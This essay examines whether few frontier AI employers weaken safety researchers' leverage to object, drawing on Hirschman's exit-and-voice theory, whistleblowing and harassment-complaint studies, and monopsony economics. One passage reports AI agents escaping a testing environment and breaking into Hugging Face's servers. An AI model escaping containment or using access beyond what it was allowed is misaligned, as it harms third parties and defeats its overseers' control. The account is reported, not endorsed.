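# Employer concentration and AI safety researchers' leverage to raise concerns

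## Voice, exit and the employees of frontier AI labs

A small number of companies, known as frontier labs, train AI models at or near the highest capability level of the time. They employ safety researchers to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI systems. When a safety researcher concludes that a model is dangerous, or that the company has cut its testing short, the company decides what to do about it. It also pays the researcher's salary, writes the confidentiality rules and often accounts for much of the researcher's wealth. If few other employers offer comparable work, a researcher who falls out with one of them may have few places to go. Labour economists call this employer concentration, meaning the degree to which a few employers account for the jobs open to a given kind of worker. Whether it makes safety researchers less able to object is disputed.

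As of late 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose main AI lab is Google DeepMind. A looser definition of the frontier includes more companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gave examples of frontier models from eight developers as of March 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China.

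### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms, exit, voice and loyalty, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defined exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication. An employee can exit by leaving the organisation or credibly threatening to leave, or use voice by speaking up, inside or outside the organisation, to try to change it. Loyalty is whatever makes some people stay and complain when they could have left.

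Exit alone gives a company little information. When a customer or an engineer leaves, the company learns that something is wrong, but from a complaint it can also learn what. Exit can also weaken voice. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children from a declining state school to private schools, so the school loses the people best able to explain where it has failed. Something similar could happen at a lab if its most worried researchers are the first to resign.

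In *Taking Voice Seriously*, a review of work on Hirschman's book, the political scientist Schoppa recounts another of Hirschman's cases, one closer to the AI industry. When three carmakers all sell unsafe cars, a customer who leaves one for another puts little pressure on any of them. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab over a practice that its competitors share is in much the same position.

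The political theorist Brian Barry objected to treating exit and voice as alternatives, because a person decides both whether to leave and whether to speak, and can combine these decisions in four ways. Departures from AI labs support his point. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of very advanced AI, left for Anthropic in 2024 and publicly accused OpenAI of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). In February 2026, safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit within about a week of each other and warned of risks as they left (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Employees who leave or stay silently are harder to count.

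Hirschman was thinking mainly of customers and members. A manager has authority over an employee that no shop has over a customer, and may treat a complaint as disloyalty. Loyal employees may therefore keep quiet, whereas Hirschman expected loyal customers to complain.

### Why employees often know first

Labs test their models before release and use some of them internally in the meantime. The people who run those tests are usually the first to see a model do something dangerous. They also know things that nobody could learn by examining the finished product, such as how long the testing lasted and who asked for it to end.

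Outsiders depend heavily on what the companies publish. Bommasani and colleagues described "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and said the public lacks information on subjects including safety and security practices, pre-deployment testing and the sources of training data. They recommended protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators.

Events in 2026 illustrate this dependence. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI brought in the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed account in late August.

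Employees do not see everything. Some harms arise once millions of people use a product, and users, doctors or the police may notice them before the lab does. A researcher on one team may also misjudge what another team has already checked. The claim that insiders see danger first is strongest for unreleased models and the testing process.

### Routes for a concern

A researcher can take a concern to several kinds of people, and may go to more than one. They are listed below, starting with those closest to the company.

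- **A manager.** This breaks no confidentiality rule and usually costs the least. But the manager may be responsible for the very launch in question, and may let the matter drop. The researcher has also put a name to the objection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation (punishment for raising a concern) in such a case, and that colleagues draw their own conclusions.

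- **An internal hotline.** OpenAI had created one for anonymous reports by June 2024, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a newsletter article from that month. Anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. If four people ran a test, a report with enough detail to act on may point to its author.

- **The board.** Directors can overrule or remove a chief executive, so this route reaches people with real authority. The researcher goes over the heads of the executives, though, and the directors may lose the fight. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman was back five days later, and most of the old board left.

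- **An outside evaluator.** An organisation such as METR can check a technical claim in a way that a board or a journalist usually cannot. The danger lies in what the researcher may share. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust, and one of them reported being told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR; the company says the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

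- **A regulator.** A government agency may have powers to demand documents or impose penalties. Ordinary whistleblower laws, however, protect people who report violations of the law, and as Sayidali and colleagues point out, a risk from AI may be serious without being illegal. Newer laws aimed at AI may leave out some of the people who need them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to California's law narrowed the group of workers eligible for protection.

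- **The press or the public.** Publicity can put pressure on a company within days. It also exposes the researcher to a claim for breach of contract, and perhaps to the suspicion of the next employer. A researcher who leaves out confidential details to reduce that danger may end up with a warning too vague to persuade anyone.

The open letter of June 2024 illustrates the last of these difficulties. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. The newsletter Platformer found the accompanying allegations thin. An organiser of the letter made only one specific complaint to the *New York Times*, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer attributed the lack of detail partly to the signatories'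 confidentiality agreements. That seems plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether a signatory is withholding strong evidence or has none.

### Equity, vesting and exit agreements

Frontier labs pay many employees partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or a contractual claim on its value. If the company grows quickly, the equity can become worth far more than the salary. An employee whose savings are largely in this equity has a financial interest in the company's reputation.

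Vesting is the schedule by which an employee comes to own promised equity. Grants often vest over four years. An employee who resigns or loses the job partway through normally forfeits whatever has not yet vested, so the cost of leaving depends a good deal on the timing.

An exit agreement is a contract a company asks a departing employee to sign, often in return for severance pay or another benefit. It may include a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep specified information secret, although employees usually sign one when they join too. Someone bound only by an NDA can still call the company reckless, as long as they don't reveal the secret information. The exit agreement may also include a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true or based on public information.

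The two kinds of pressure can combine. If an employee refuses to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a company can use a clawback, a contract term that lets it cancel or take back equity the employee has already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, before the company backed down.

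### Two claims about who holds the power

According to the argument that employer concentration silences researchers, safety researchers have poor outside options because only a few employers run frontier models. An outside option is the best alternative an employee would have after losing or leaving the job, counting pay, work and mission. Researchers with poor outside options have more reason to fear dismissal, and their threats to quit are hard to believe, so they will speak up less or raise only the concerns that management is willing to hear.

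Economists would say that a lab in this position has monopsony power, meaning it can offer worse pay or conditions than a competitive market would without losing most of its staff. The evidence for monopsony power is usually about wages. The argument also depends on freedom to object being one of the conditions an employer can worsen. A lab could pay extremely well and still offer very little of that freedom.

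The value of a safety researcher's outside option depends on mission as well as pay. A dismissed researcher can probably find well-paid programming work. But if they took the job to make frontier models safer, and can do that only with access to those models, a good salary elsewhere replaces only part of what they lost. People who care less about the mission have better outside options in the same job market.

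The rival claim is that researchers hold the power because few people can do frontier research and the labs compete fiercely to hire them. A lab that loses a respected researcher may lose them to a direct competitor. On this view, having few employers is no great handicap, because two or three companies bidding hard for a worker can give them more bargaining power than fifty indifferent ones. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion within their companies and reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic.

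### What leverage requires

Leverage is an employee's ability to change an employer's decision because ignoring or punishing the employee would harm the employer. It requires that the employee can withstand the consequences of speaking up and that the employer would lose too much by ignoring them.

Political scientists have put a version of this into a formal model. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, modelled a government that tries to take something from a citizen, who can then leave, protest or put up with it. As Schoppa sets out their result, the government gives way only if two conditions hold. With an employer and an employee in place of the government and the citizen, they are:

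1. The employee's cost of leaving is smaller than the value to the employee of the concession.
2. The employer's loss if the employee leaves is larger than the cost of conceding.

An employee's threat to leave is credible only if they have somewhere else to go, and it gives them leverage only if the employer needs them. Otherwise the employer can believe the threat and let them go. The Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market, met both conditions in its relationship with the government. Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to protest, because they knew it could move its money abroad.

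The chain is mainly about the first condition and the rival claim mainly about the second, so both could be partly right. A researcher with vested equity and savings may be free to say anything, yet work on a problem the lab considers dispensable. A star researcher whom the lab wants to keep may still have several million dollars left to vest. Talent may also be scarcer in some roles than in others, so a lab might fight to keep the people who make its models more capable but replace the people who find faults in them. Platformer described a recurring pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter that one would expect where the second condition fails: the company hires idealistic staff to build safeguards, loses interest, and dissolves the team when its members speak out.

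The first condition is harder to meet for safety concessions than for pay. A researcher who bargains for a raise receives it, but one who bargains for another month of testing bears all the personal risk for a benefit that everybody shares. Each employee therefore has a reason to let someone else object, which economists call free riding. Conviction has plainly outweighed that reason for some people, but a calculation of private gain will usually favour silence.

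Schoppa disputes the idea that voice without an exit threat is powerless. He objects that such models rest on the assumption that people have already organised, when the difficulty of leaving may be what causes them to organise. People with nowhere to go have to fix the place they are in. If something suddenly makes all of them worse off, each may expect the others to join a protest, and participation can climb quickly. He concludes that leaders respond both when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, and that members in between are in the worst position. Safety researchers may well be in that middle position. They can leave, and enough of them do to relieve the pressure inside, but they give up a good deal by leaving.

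The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 remains the clearest demonstration of what staff can do together. The vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless Altman was reinstated as chief executive, and he was. But according to Platformer, one attraction of his return was that their own equity would be worth millions of dollars. If the same employees threatened to quit unless a profitable model was delayed, they would be acting against their financial interests.

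## How outside options affect the decision to speak, leave or stay silent

Before a whole staff threatens to quit, individual employees have to decide whether to say anything at all. Economists often describe this kind of choice with a threshold model, in which a person speaks only if the problem is serious enough to justify the risk. In a simple version, a safety researcher speaks when:

*chance of changing the decision × value placed on the change > chance of dismissal × loss from dismissal + expected penalties*

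The value placed on the change is the most the researcher would give up to be certain of getting it. The expected penalties are the legal and financial costs of speaking, apart from the lost job, multiplied by their probability. These costs might include damages for breach of contract. The loss from dismissal is the value of staying minus the value of the outside option. Both values include more than pay and are expressed in dollars only for convenience.

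### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants an extra month of testing before a release and would give up $1 million to guarantee it. They think an objection has a 10% chance of succeeding, so speaking up is worth $100,000 to them. They see a 20% chance of being fired for objecting, and the next two years at the lab are worth $2 million to them. These numbers are invented.

| | Good outside option | Poor outside option | Good outside option, with a penalty |
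|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | $1,800,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Loss from dismissal | $200,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss from dismissal | $40,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected penalty | $0 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Total expected cost of speaking | $40,000 | $160,000 | $110,000 |
| Decision | Speaks | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| Value of the change above which they would speak | $400,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,100,000 |

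The researcher speaks up about a problem when they have a good outside option, but stays silent about the same problem when they have a poor one. The penalty in the last column is a 10% chance of losing $700,000 in a contract dispute, which is enough to keep the researcher silent even when they could easily find another job.

The bottom row shows how serious a problem must be before a researcher will speak up about it. A researcher with a poor outside option will still raise a problem they consider grave enough, but will stay silent about many moderate ones. They will also stay silent about many uncertain concerns, because a researcher who thinks there is only a one in four chance that a problem is real will give up much less to have it fixed. This matters for AI safety, where the first signs of a problem are often ambiguous. A manager who hears only about the worst problems could easily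 conclude that there are few others.

The researcher can also leave. Working on a release they believe is dangerous may make the job worth less to them. The researcher with the good outside option would rather leave than stay silent if this lowers the value of staying by more than $200,000. For the researcher with the poor outside option, the threshold is $800,000. A researcher who would rather leave loses nothing by being dismissed, so the penalties are the only risk in objecting as they leave.

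A researcher's outside option may be worse after a dismissal than after a resignation. *Employment Harm from Disclosure of Investigations of Workplace Misconduct and Sexual Harassment* (Hersch and Viscusi, 2026) reports a hiring experiment that found considerable opposition to calling back applicants whom an employer had investigated for misconduct, even when the investigation had found none. A lab that responds to a researcher's objection by investigating them could therefore damage their job prospects even if it finds no misconduct.

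### When the employer gives way

The employer, as before, gives way if losing the employee would cost it more than conceding. But it cannot be sure that the employee will leave, so it has to multiply that cost by its probability:

*chance that the employee leaves if refused × cost of losing them > cost of the concession*

Suppose a researcher asks a lab for an extra month of testing, which would cost the lab $1 million. Losing the researcher would cost it $3 million in delays and recruitment. If the researcher has a good outside option, the lab might see a 50% chance that they will leave if it refuses. Refusing then has an expected cost of $1.5 million, so the lab would do better financially to agree. If the researcher has a poor outside option and the chance is only 10%, the expected cost of refusing is $300,000, and the lab would do better financially to refuse.

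The outside option therefore affects the researcher's decision in two ways. It determines how much they would lose if dismissed, and it affects their chance of success, for which the table uses a fixed 10%. If a poor outside option cuts that chance to 5%, the threshold doubles from $1.6 million to $3.2 million.

A month's delay to a major release would probably cost a frontier lab far more than $1 million. If it cost $50 million, the lab would not agree to it just to keep one researcher, however good that researcher's other offers were. An individual has a better chance of winning a smaller concession, such as one more test or a franker paragraph in a public report. Losing a researcher can also cost the lab more if colleagues follow them out or the departure attracts publicity.

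An employer can also limit what its staff know. Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which very large rewards make whistleblowing less likely, because employees no longer receive the information they would need to report a problem. A lab that expected its researchers to speak freely might likewise let fewer of them see sensitive test results. That would protect the lab from objections without any threat of dismissal, but it would make the researchers worse at their jobs.

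### Why easy exit can weaken voice

In the cases discussed so far, a better outside option has only helped. It can also do harm, as in Hirschman's example of the parents who leave a declining school. He got the idea from Nigeria's railways, which had performed badly for years despite competition from trucks. The customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks, so the railway lost its best critics. Losing their business put little financial pressure on it to improve, because the government covered its losses.

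The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose a lab has ten safety researchers with poor outside options. Three of them value the extra month of testing at $2 million each, and the other seven value it at $300,000 each. The threshold for speaking is $1.6 million, so the three speak. Then a rival lab with better testing starts hiring, and the threshold falls to $400,000 for everyone. The three leave for the rival. The seven who remain value the extra month at less than even the lower threshold, so they stay silent.

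Whether a better outside option produces more voice or less should depend on several things.

- **How good the other job is.** Voice should be strongest when the outside option is almost as good as staying. The researcher has little to fear from dismissal but would still prefer to keep the job. If the other job is clearly better, many people will just take it.

- **Whether leaving solves the problem.** A customer who switches from trains to trucks no longer suffers from the trains. A researcher who leaves a lab may have a clearer conscience, but the lab can still release the model. Someone whose main concern is the public therefore has more reason to stay and argue, at least until they decide that arguing is useless.

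- **Whether the employer misses the people who leave.** If a lab can replace them with someone less worried, it has got rid of a critic cheaply.

- **Whether they can still speak afterwards.** Former employees cannot lose the job again, but they no longer see new test results, and a contract may restrict what they say.

The first of these seems to conflict with Schoppa's view that people who can leave only with some difficulty are in the worst position, but Schoppa was writing about groups, whose members may organise because none of them can leave. An individual researcher deciding whether to raise a concern cannot count on others to organise.

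### Harassment complaints and the cost of losing a job

The most direct evidence that outside options affect complaints comes from research on sexual harassment, a very different workplace problem. The economists Gordon Dahl and Matthew Knepper studied harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against discrimination at work. They circulated drafts for several years, including *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (2022), and the *American Economic Review* published the final article in March 2026.

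In anonymous surveys, at least 1 in 28 US workers reports experiencing sexual harassment at work in a given year, but only about 1 in 11,000 files a charge. Workers have good reason to fear retaliation. About 64% of the sexual harassment charges filed between 2000 and 2015 involved retaliation, compared with 31% of charges that did not concern harassment.

Dahl and Knepper used a threshold model much like the one above. A worker compares the expected benefit of a complaint with the risk of a retaliatory firing, and the outside option is:

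*chance of finding a new job × its wage + chance of not finding one × unemployment benefit*

Higher unemployment lowers the chance of finding a job, and a cut in benefits lowers the income of anyone who fails to find one. Either should make workers put up with worse treatment before they complain.

Nobody can count the complaints that workers decide not to make, so Dahl and Knepper examined the complaints that workers filed. If workers are more selective and report only more severe or clear-cut harassment, a larger share of their complaints should succeed. Dahl and Knepper therefore used merit as a proxy for selectivity. A charge has merit if the employer settles, if the worker withdraws it after receiving some benefit, or if the agency investigates and finds reasonable cause. The method works only if the agency applies the same standard whether the economy is strong or weak.

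A one-percentage-point increase in a county's unemployment raised the share of sexual harassment charges with merit by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.29%, according to the online appendix to Dahl and Knepper's *Why is Sexual Harassment Underreported?*. The published estimates cover charges from 1995 to 2016, about 25.5% of which had merit. The effect is small, since the 5.5-point rise in US unemployment during the Great Recession would imply an increase of only about 0.4 points in that share. Even its rough size is uncertain, because the estimate was more than five times as large when Dahl and Knepper used the unemployment rate instead of the number of unemployed people.

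They found no comparable effect for discrimination charges that did not involve harassment. Those charges lead to retaliation about half as often as harassment charges do, so the difference is at least consistent with their explanation. Settlements did not drive the result either. The increase was clearer in cases where the agency found reasonable cause than in settlements, which workers short of money in a recession might accept more readily.

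**North Carolina's benefit cut.** In July 2013 North Carolina reduced its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 a week and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. The most a worker could receive from the state fell from about $14,000 to $7,000. The state also tightened its eligibility rules, and its workers lost access to up to 47 further weeks of federal benefits. The state made the cut because its unemployment fund was close to insolvency. This helps the study, because if the state had been responding to changes in its job market, the effects of the cut would be harder to separate from the effects of those changes.

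Dahl and Knepper compared North Carolina with other Southern states that had not changed their benefits. Relative to those states, the share of charges with merit rose by 6.7 percentage points from a base of 21.1%, a 31.8% increase. The standard error was 2.4 points, giving a plausible range of about 2 to 11 points. They also tested whether the result held if North Carolina had already been drifting away from the other states. It did, unless the trend was allowed to change by about 5 percentage points from one period to the next.

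The main North Carolina figure hardly changed between the 2022 draft and publication. Some of the other results did.

| Result | 2022 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in merit for each extra point of unemployment | 0.5–0.7% | 0.29% by county; 0.52% by state and industry |
| Number of charges when unemployment rises | Slight increase, imprecise | Slight decrease by state and industry, imprecise |
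| Rise in merit after North Carolina's cut | 7 points (33%) | 6.7 points (31.8%) |
| Number of charges after North Carolina's cut | Little change | Little change (2.3% lower, standard error 7.5) |
| Smaller benefit cuts in six other states | Clear rise in merit only in Georgia | Rise in merit when pooled, of roughly 2 to 7 points |

The number of charges stayed flat, but it should have fallen if fear kept people quiet. Dahl and Knepper argue that employers behave worse when they know workers will tolerate more, and that some of this additional harassment leads to new complaints. National Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose by 150% from their 2004 level as unemployment peaked in the Great Recession, while the number of charges barely changed. This suggests that harassment increased, but people search for many reasons, including news stories, and the national data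 cannot separate these.

Dahl and Knepper acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the rise in merit came from workers who kept quiet and how much from employers who behaved worse, so the 6.7 points don't directly measure silence. In their model, both causes begin with workers' reluctance to report. The draft included a rough estimate that the North Carolina cut deterred 307 complaints, compared with 778 that workers filed. The estimate assumed that none of the missing complaints would have had merit, which the draft calls the most conservative assumption.

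Oddly, one state's benefit cut also appears to have had a far larger effect than the worst recession in decades. Timing may be part of the reason, since North Carolina cut its benefits when unemployment was still around 9%, and people value benefits more when jobs are scarce. A single state's experience could also exaggerate the effect, though the pooled result from the six other states makes a complete fluke less likely. The cuts seem to have weakened workers in other ways too. Dahl and Knepper (2026) found in *Unemployment Insurance, Starting Salaries, and Jobs* that starting salaries fell by 1.2–5.5% in seven states that reduced benefits.

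The results offer little support for Hirschman's worry in this setting. High unemployment makes it harder to leave a job, so if being stuck in a job made people more inclined to complain, the number of charges should have risen with unemployment. In the published estimates by state and industry, charges fell slightly or did not change.

### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

*The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined the opposite change and a subject closer to AI safety. When unemployment benefits rose sharply in the United States, employees filed more complaints with the regulator about safety at their facilities.

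Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that violations and penalties increased along with complaints, so at least some of the additional complaints were about real problems. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, as measured by poor employee relations, weak internal controls and weak monitoring. The threshold model implies this pattern, because it multiplies the loss from dismissal by the probability of dismissal. If an employer never fires anyone for complaining, a better outside option makes no difference.

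Dahl and Knepper found that workers were more selective about complaining when losing a job became more costly. Consistent with this, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found more complaints when losing a job became less costly. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos counted complaints directly, so they did not have to infer unfiled complaints from the merit of filed ones.

Employees may stay silent because they doubt that speaking will achieve anything. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, name uncertainty about whether regulators will investigate as a reason for silence, alongside fear of retaliation. A lower chance of dismissal also appears to help. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell substantially in US states that banned retaliatory firing.

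Financial rewards can also make people more likely to speak up. Under the False Claims Act, a US law, people who sue over fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that more people sued after court decisions increased these rewards.

### How far the results apply to AI researchers

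The direction of these effects probably carries over to AI researchers, but the sizes do not. North Carolina took away at most about $7,000 in state benefits from each unemployed worker. The average expected payout from an EEOC charge was only about $6,000, so the cut might have affected people's decisions. A loss of that size would matter little to a frontier researcher. Many have savings that would support them for far longer than any unemployment benefit, although unvested equity can make their loss from dismissal much larger in dollars.

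Dahl and Knepper compared industries with high and low wages. A one-percentage-point rise in unemployment increased the merit of complaints by 0.55% in industries with above-median pay and by 0.40% in the rest, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out zero. The effect may well persist among better-paid workers, but the above-median group covers half of all industries, and most people in it earn far less than a frontier researcher.

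Harassed workers want an end to their own mistreatment, which the law already forbids. A safety researcher often has no broken law to point to and is tempted to let bolder colleagues speak up instead, so they may stay silent even when the personal consequences of speaking would be modest.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that neither Dahl and Knepper nor Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested the effect of employer concentration. Equitable Growth, summarizing Dahl and Knepper's work, reasonably lists a shortage of alternative employers among the things that can worsen outside options, but both studies examined changes in unemployment and benefits. A recession makes many kinds of jobs harder to find, whereas concentration among frontier labs mainly limits jobs that involve the same work.

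How much this matters depends on how much the researcher values that work. In the worked example, suppose that $600,000 of the $2 million value of staying comes from working to make frontier models safer, and that another company offers the same pay for ordinary programming. Dismissal would still cost the researcher $600,000. Since the probability of dismissal is 20%, the expected cost is $120,000. That exceeds the $100,000 they expect to gain by speaking, so they stay silent even though dismissal would not reduce their pay.

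But people who care that much about safety will usually also care more about the extra month of testing, which gives them a stronger reason to speak. In the example, an objection is half as likely to succeed as it is to get the researcher fired. So if their commitment to the work adds a dollar to what they stand to lose, it must also add at least two dollars to the value they place on the extra month, or it will make them less likely to speak.

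## What employer concentration does to workers in other markets

Economists have studied the effects of employer concentration itself in many occupations, mostly by looking at pay.

### Why an employer with few rivals can pay less

Suppose a company employs ten engineers at $200,000 each and is considering hiring an eleventh. In a perfectly competitive market, it could hire another at the going rate. With few rivals, it has already hired the people most willing to work there, and has to offer $210,000 to attract one more. If it pays everyone the same, it must also give the other ten a raise of $10,000 each. The eleventh engineer therefore costs $310,000. If that engineer would bring in only $300,000, the company keeps ten engineers at $200,000 each.

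How far pay falls below what workers bring in depends on how readily they come and go. Economists measure this with the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, η, which is the percentage change in a company's workforce when it changes its own pay by 1%. In the example a 5% raise brings in 10% more engineers, so η is 2. The standard formula for the wage is:

*wage = η / (1 + η) × what one more worker would bring in*

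This shortfall is called the markdown. When η is 2, each worker is paid two-thirds of the revenue that one more worker would bring in. When η is 10, the share is 91%, and in a perfectly competitive market, where η is infinite, it is 100%.

*Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) reviews 73 studies that estimated η. The median estimate was 1.9, and most were between 1 and 4. Employers in many ordinary labour markets therefore seem to have considerable monopsony power. The markdown formula assumes that pay is the company's only tool and that the company faces no other constraint, so actual markdowns can be larger or smaller.

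It also assumes that the company sets one wage for everybody, whereas sought-after AI researchers often negotiate their own. Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2022), in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, describe pay as a bargain in which the wage is a weighted average of what the worker produces and the worker's outside option. If both have equal weight, a researcher who produces $600,000 and could earn $300,000 elsewhere gets $450,000. If fewer employers mean fewer competing offers, and the outside option falls to $200,000, the same researcher gets $400,000.

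Concentration is only one source of employers' power over workers. Employers can also have power because workers don't know about other jobs or prefer their own for reasons other than pay. Caldwell and colleagues think these non-pay differences between jobs are probably the largest source. A lab could therefore have power over a researcher who believes in its mission even if fifty other companies were hiring. A very large employer may also have little power over people who would happily work elsewhere.

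One additional employer can greatly reduce another's power to hold down pay. In *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026) used randomised changes in the pay of Uber drivers, some of whom could also drive for a competitor. Access to that competitor nearly doubled η, the elasticity of drivers' labour supply to Uber, and cut the implied markdown from 68% to about 50%.

### Measuring concentration

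Economists usually measure employer concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each employer's percentage share of the jobs in a market. The index is 10,000 when one employer has all the jobs and close to zero when they are spread across thousands of tiny employers.

| | Five equal employers | One dominant employer |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of jobs | 20% each | 60%, and four with 10% each |
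| Calculation | 5 × 20² | 60² + 4 × 10² |
| HHI | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Number of equal employers with the same HHI | 5 | 2.5 |

Both markets have five employers, but the second is twice as concentrated. The index is the chance that the same employer posted two vacancies a worker comes across at random, which is 20% in the first market and 40% in the second. The search model in *Granular Search, Market Structure, and Wages* is based on a similar idea, that workers cannot avoid a big employer because they are likely to encounter it again.

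In a simple textbook model, each company's η is the elasticity for the whole market divided by the company's share of the jobs. If the market elasticity is 0.4, a company with 20% of the jobs has an η of 2 and pays workers two-thirds of what one more worker would bring in. A company with 60% has an η of 0.67 and pays 40% of that amount. Economists have criticised this model, so its prediction that pay falls as a company's share rises is more reliable than the exact numbers.

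The HHI also depends heavily on how one defines the market, because it treats every job inside the market as equally good and every job outside as irrelevant. The same frontier lab might be one of a handful of employers in a market for frontier safety researchers, or one of many thousands in a market for programmers.

### Concentration and pay in the United States

Wages are lower where employers are more concentrated, but that alone doesn't show that concentration lowers them, since a struggling local economy could cause both. In *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2024) therefore looked for changes in concentration that were unrelated to local conditions.

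Schubert and colleagues used large companies' national hiring waves to predict changes in employer concentration for occupations in hundreds of US metropolitan areas from 2011 to 2019. In their hypothetical example, State Farm is the biggest employer of insurance agents in Bloomington, Illinois, while other insurers dominate in Amarillo, Texas. If State Farm's brand improves and it hires more agents across the country, concentration should rise more in Bloomington than in Amarillo. Because the cause is national, comparing later wages in the two cities gives a better estimate of concentration's own effect. They also controlled for growth in vacancies, because a hiring wave can raise wages by increasing the demand for workers.

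A worker's market may include other occupations, so the researchers used 16 million resumes to see where people go when they change jobs. In the median occupation, 24% of people who changed jobs also changed occupation. The researchers then estimated how much less a worker earns at the 95th percentile of employer concentration than at the median. The estimates are in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small.

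| Wage loss, in log points | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Quarter of occupations that are hardest to leave | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| Quarter that are easiest to leave | Close to zero | About 3 |
| Average when the market includes likely alternative occupations | Not in the headline results | 14 |

The average more than doubled between versions, which is a good reason not to rely on any single figure. In both versions, though, concentration cost registered nurses and security guards, who seldom change occupation, much more than bank tellers. In the 2024 version, the median worker faced an HHI of 137, equivalent to about 73 equal employers, and the worker at the 95th percentile faced 1,845, or between five and six. A market of five equal employers would therefore be unusually concentrated by American standards, but far from unheard of.

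Safety researchers who would settle for ordinary programming jobs are more like the bank tellers, while those committed to frontier safety work are more like the nurses.

Concentration may also slow people's movement between jobs. Engbom, Baksy and Caratelli (2026) found in *The Long-Term Decline of the U.S. Job Ladder* that differences between states were consistent with rising concentration and noncompetes reducing workers' opportunities to find better jobs. They estimate that these changes reduced annual real wage growth by 0.68 percentage points.

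### Concentration and job security in Europe

An employer with monopsony power can also offer less job security. *Labor Market Concentration, Wages, and Job Security in Europe* (Bassanini, Bovini and colleagues, 2026) uses administrative records from six countries to study whether workers had permanent or temporary contracts. The table shows the effect of raising concentration by one standard deviation, a typical difference between markets.

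| Country | Daily wage | Chance of a permanent contract when hired | Chance that a temporary contract becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −3.5% | No data | No data |
| France | −2.4% | −5% | No data |
| Germany | −2.1% | −6% | No data |
| Portugal | −2.5% | −24% | No data |
| Italy | No data | No clear effect | −28% |
| Spain | No data | No clear effect | −8% |

Concentration's effects on job security were at least twice as large as its effects on wages in every country where Bassanini and colleagues could compare the two. They think this is because industry-wide collective agreements set much of the pay in these countries but usually leave the type of contract to the employer, so employers are freer to use their power over contracts than over pay. Data from Germany and Portugal support this explanation. Where industry-wide agreements covered more workers, concentration had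 a smaller effect on wages but no smaller an effect on contracts.

This matters for dissent because an employer can remove a temporary worker by letting the contract run out, without having to give a reason. The result doesn't apply directly to American labs, since most US employees can be dismissed at short notice anyway. But it shows that wages can be a poor guide to how much power an employer has.

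### The Silicon Valley no-poach agreements

Employers can also agree not to compete for workers. In the 2000s, technology companies often recruited by cold-calling people who worked for a rival. California does not allow noncompete agreements (Fortune, 2015), so the companies could not use them to stop these people from moving. Their executives instead agreed privately not to recruit each other's staff.

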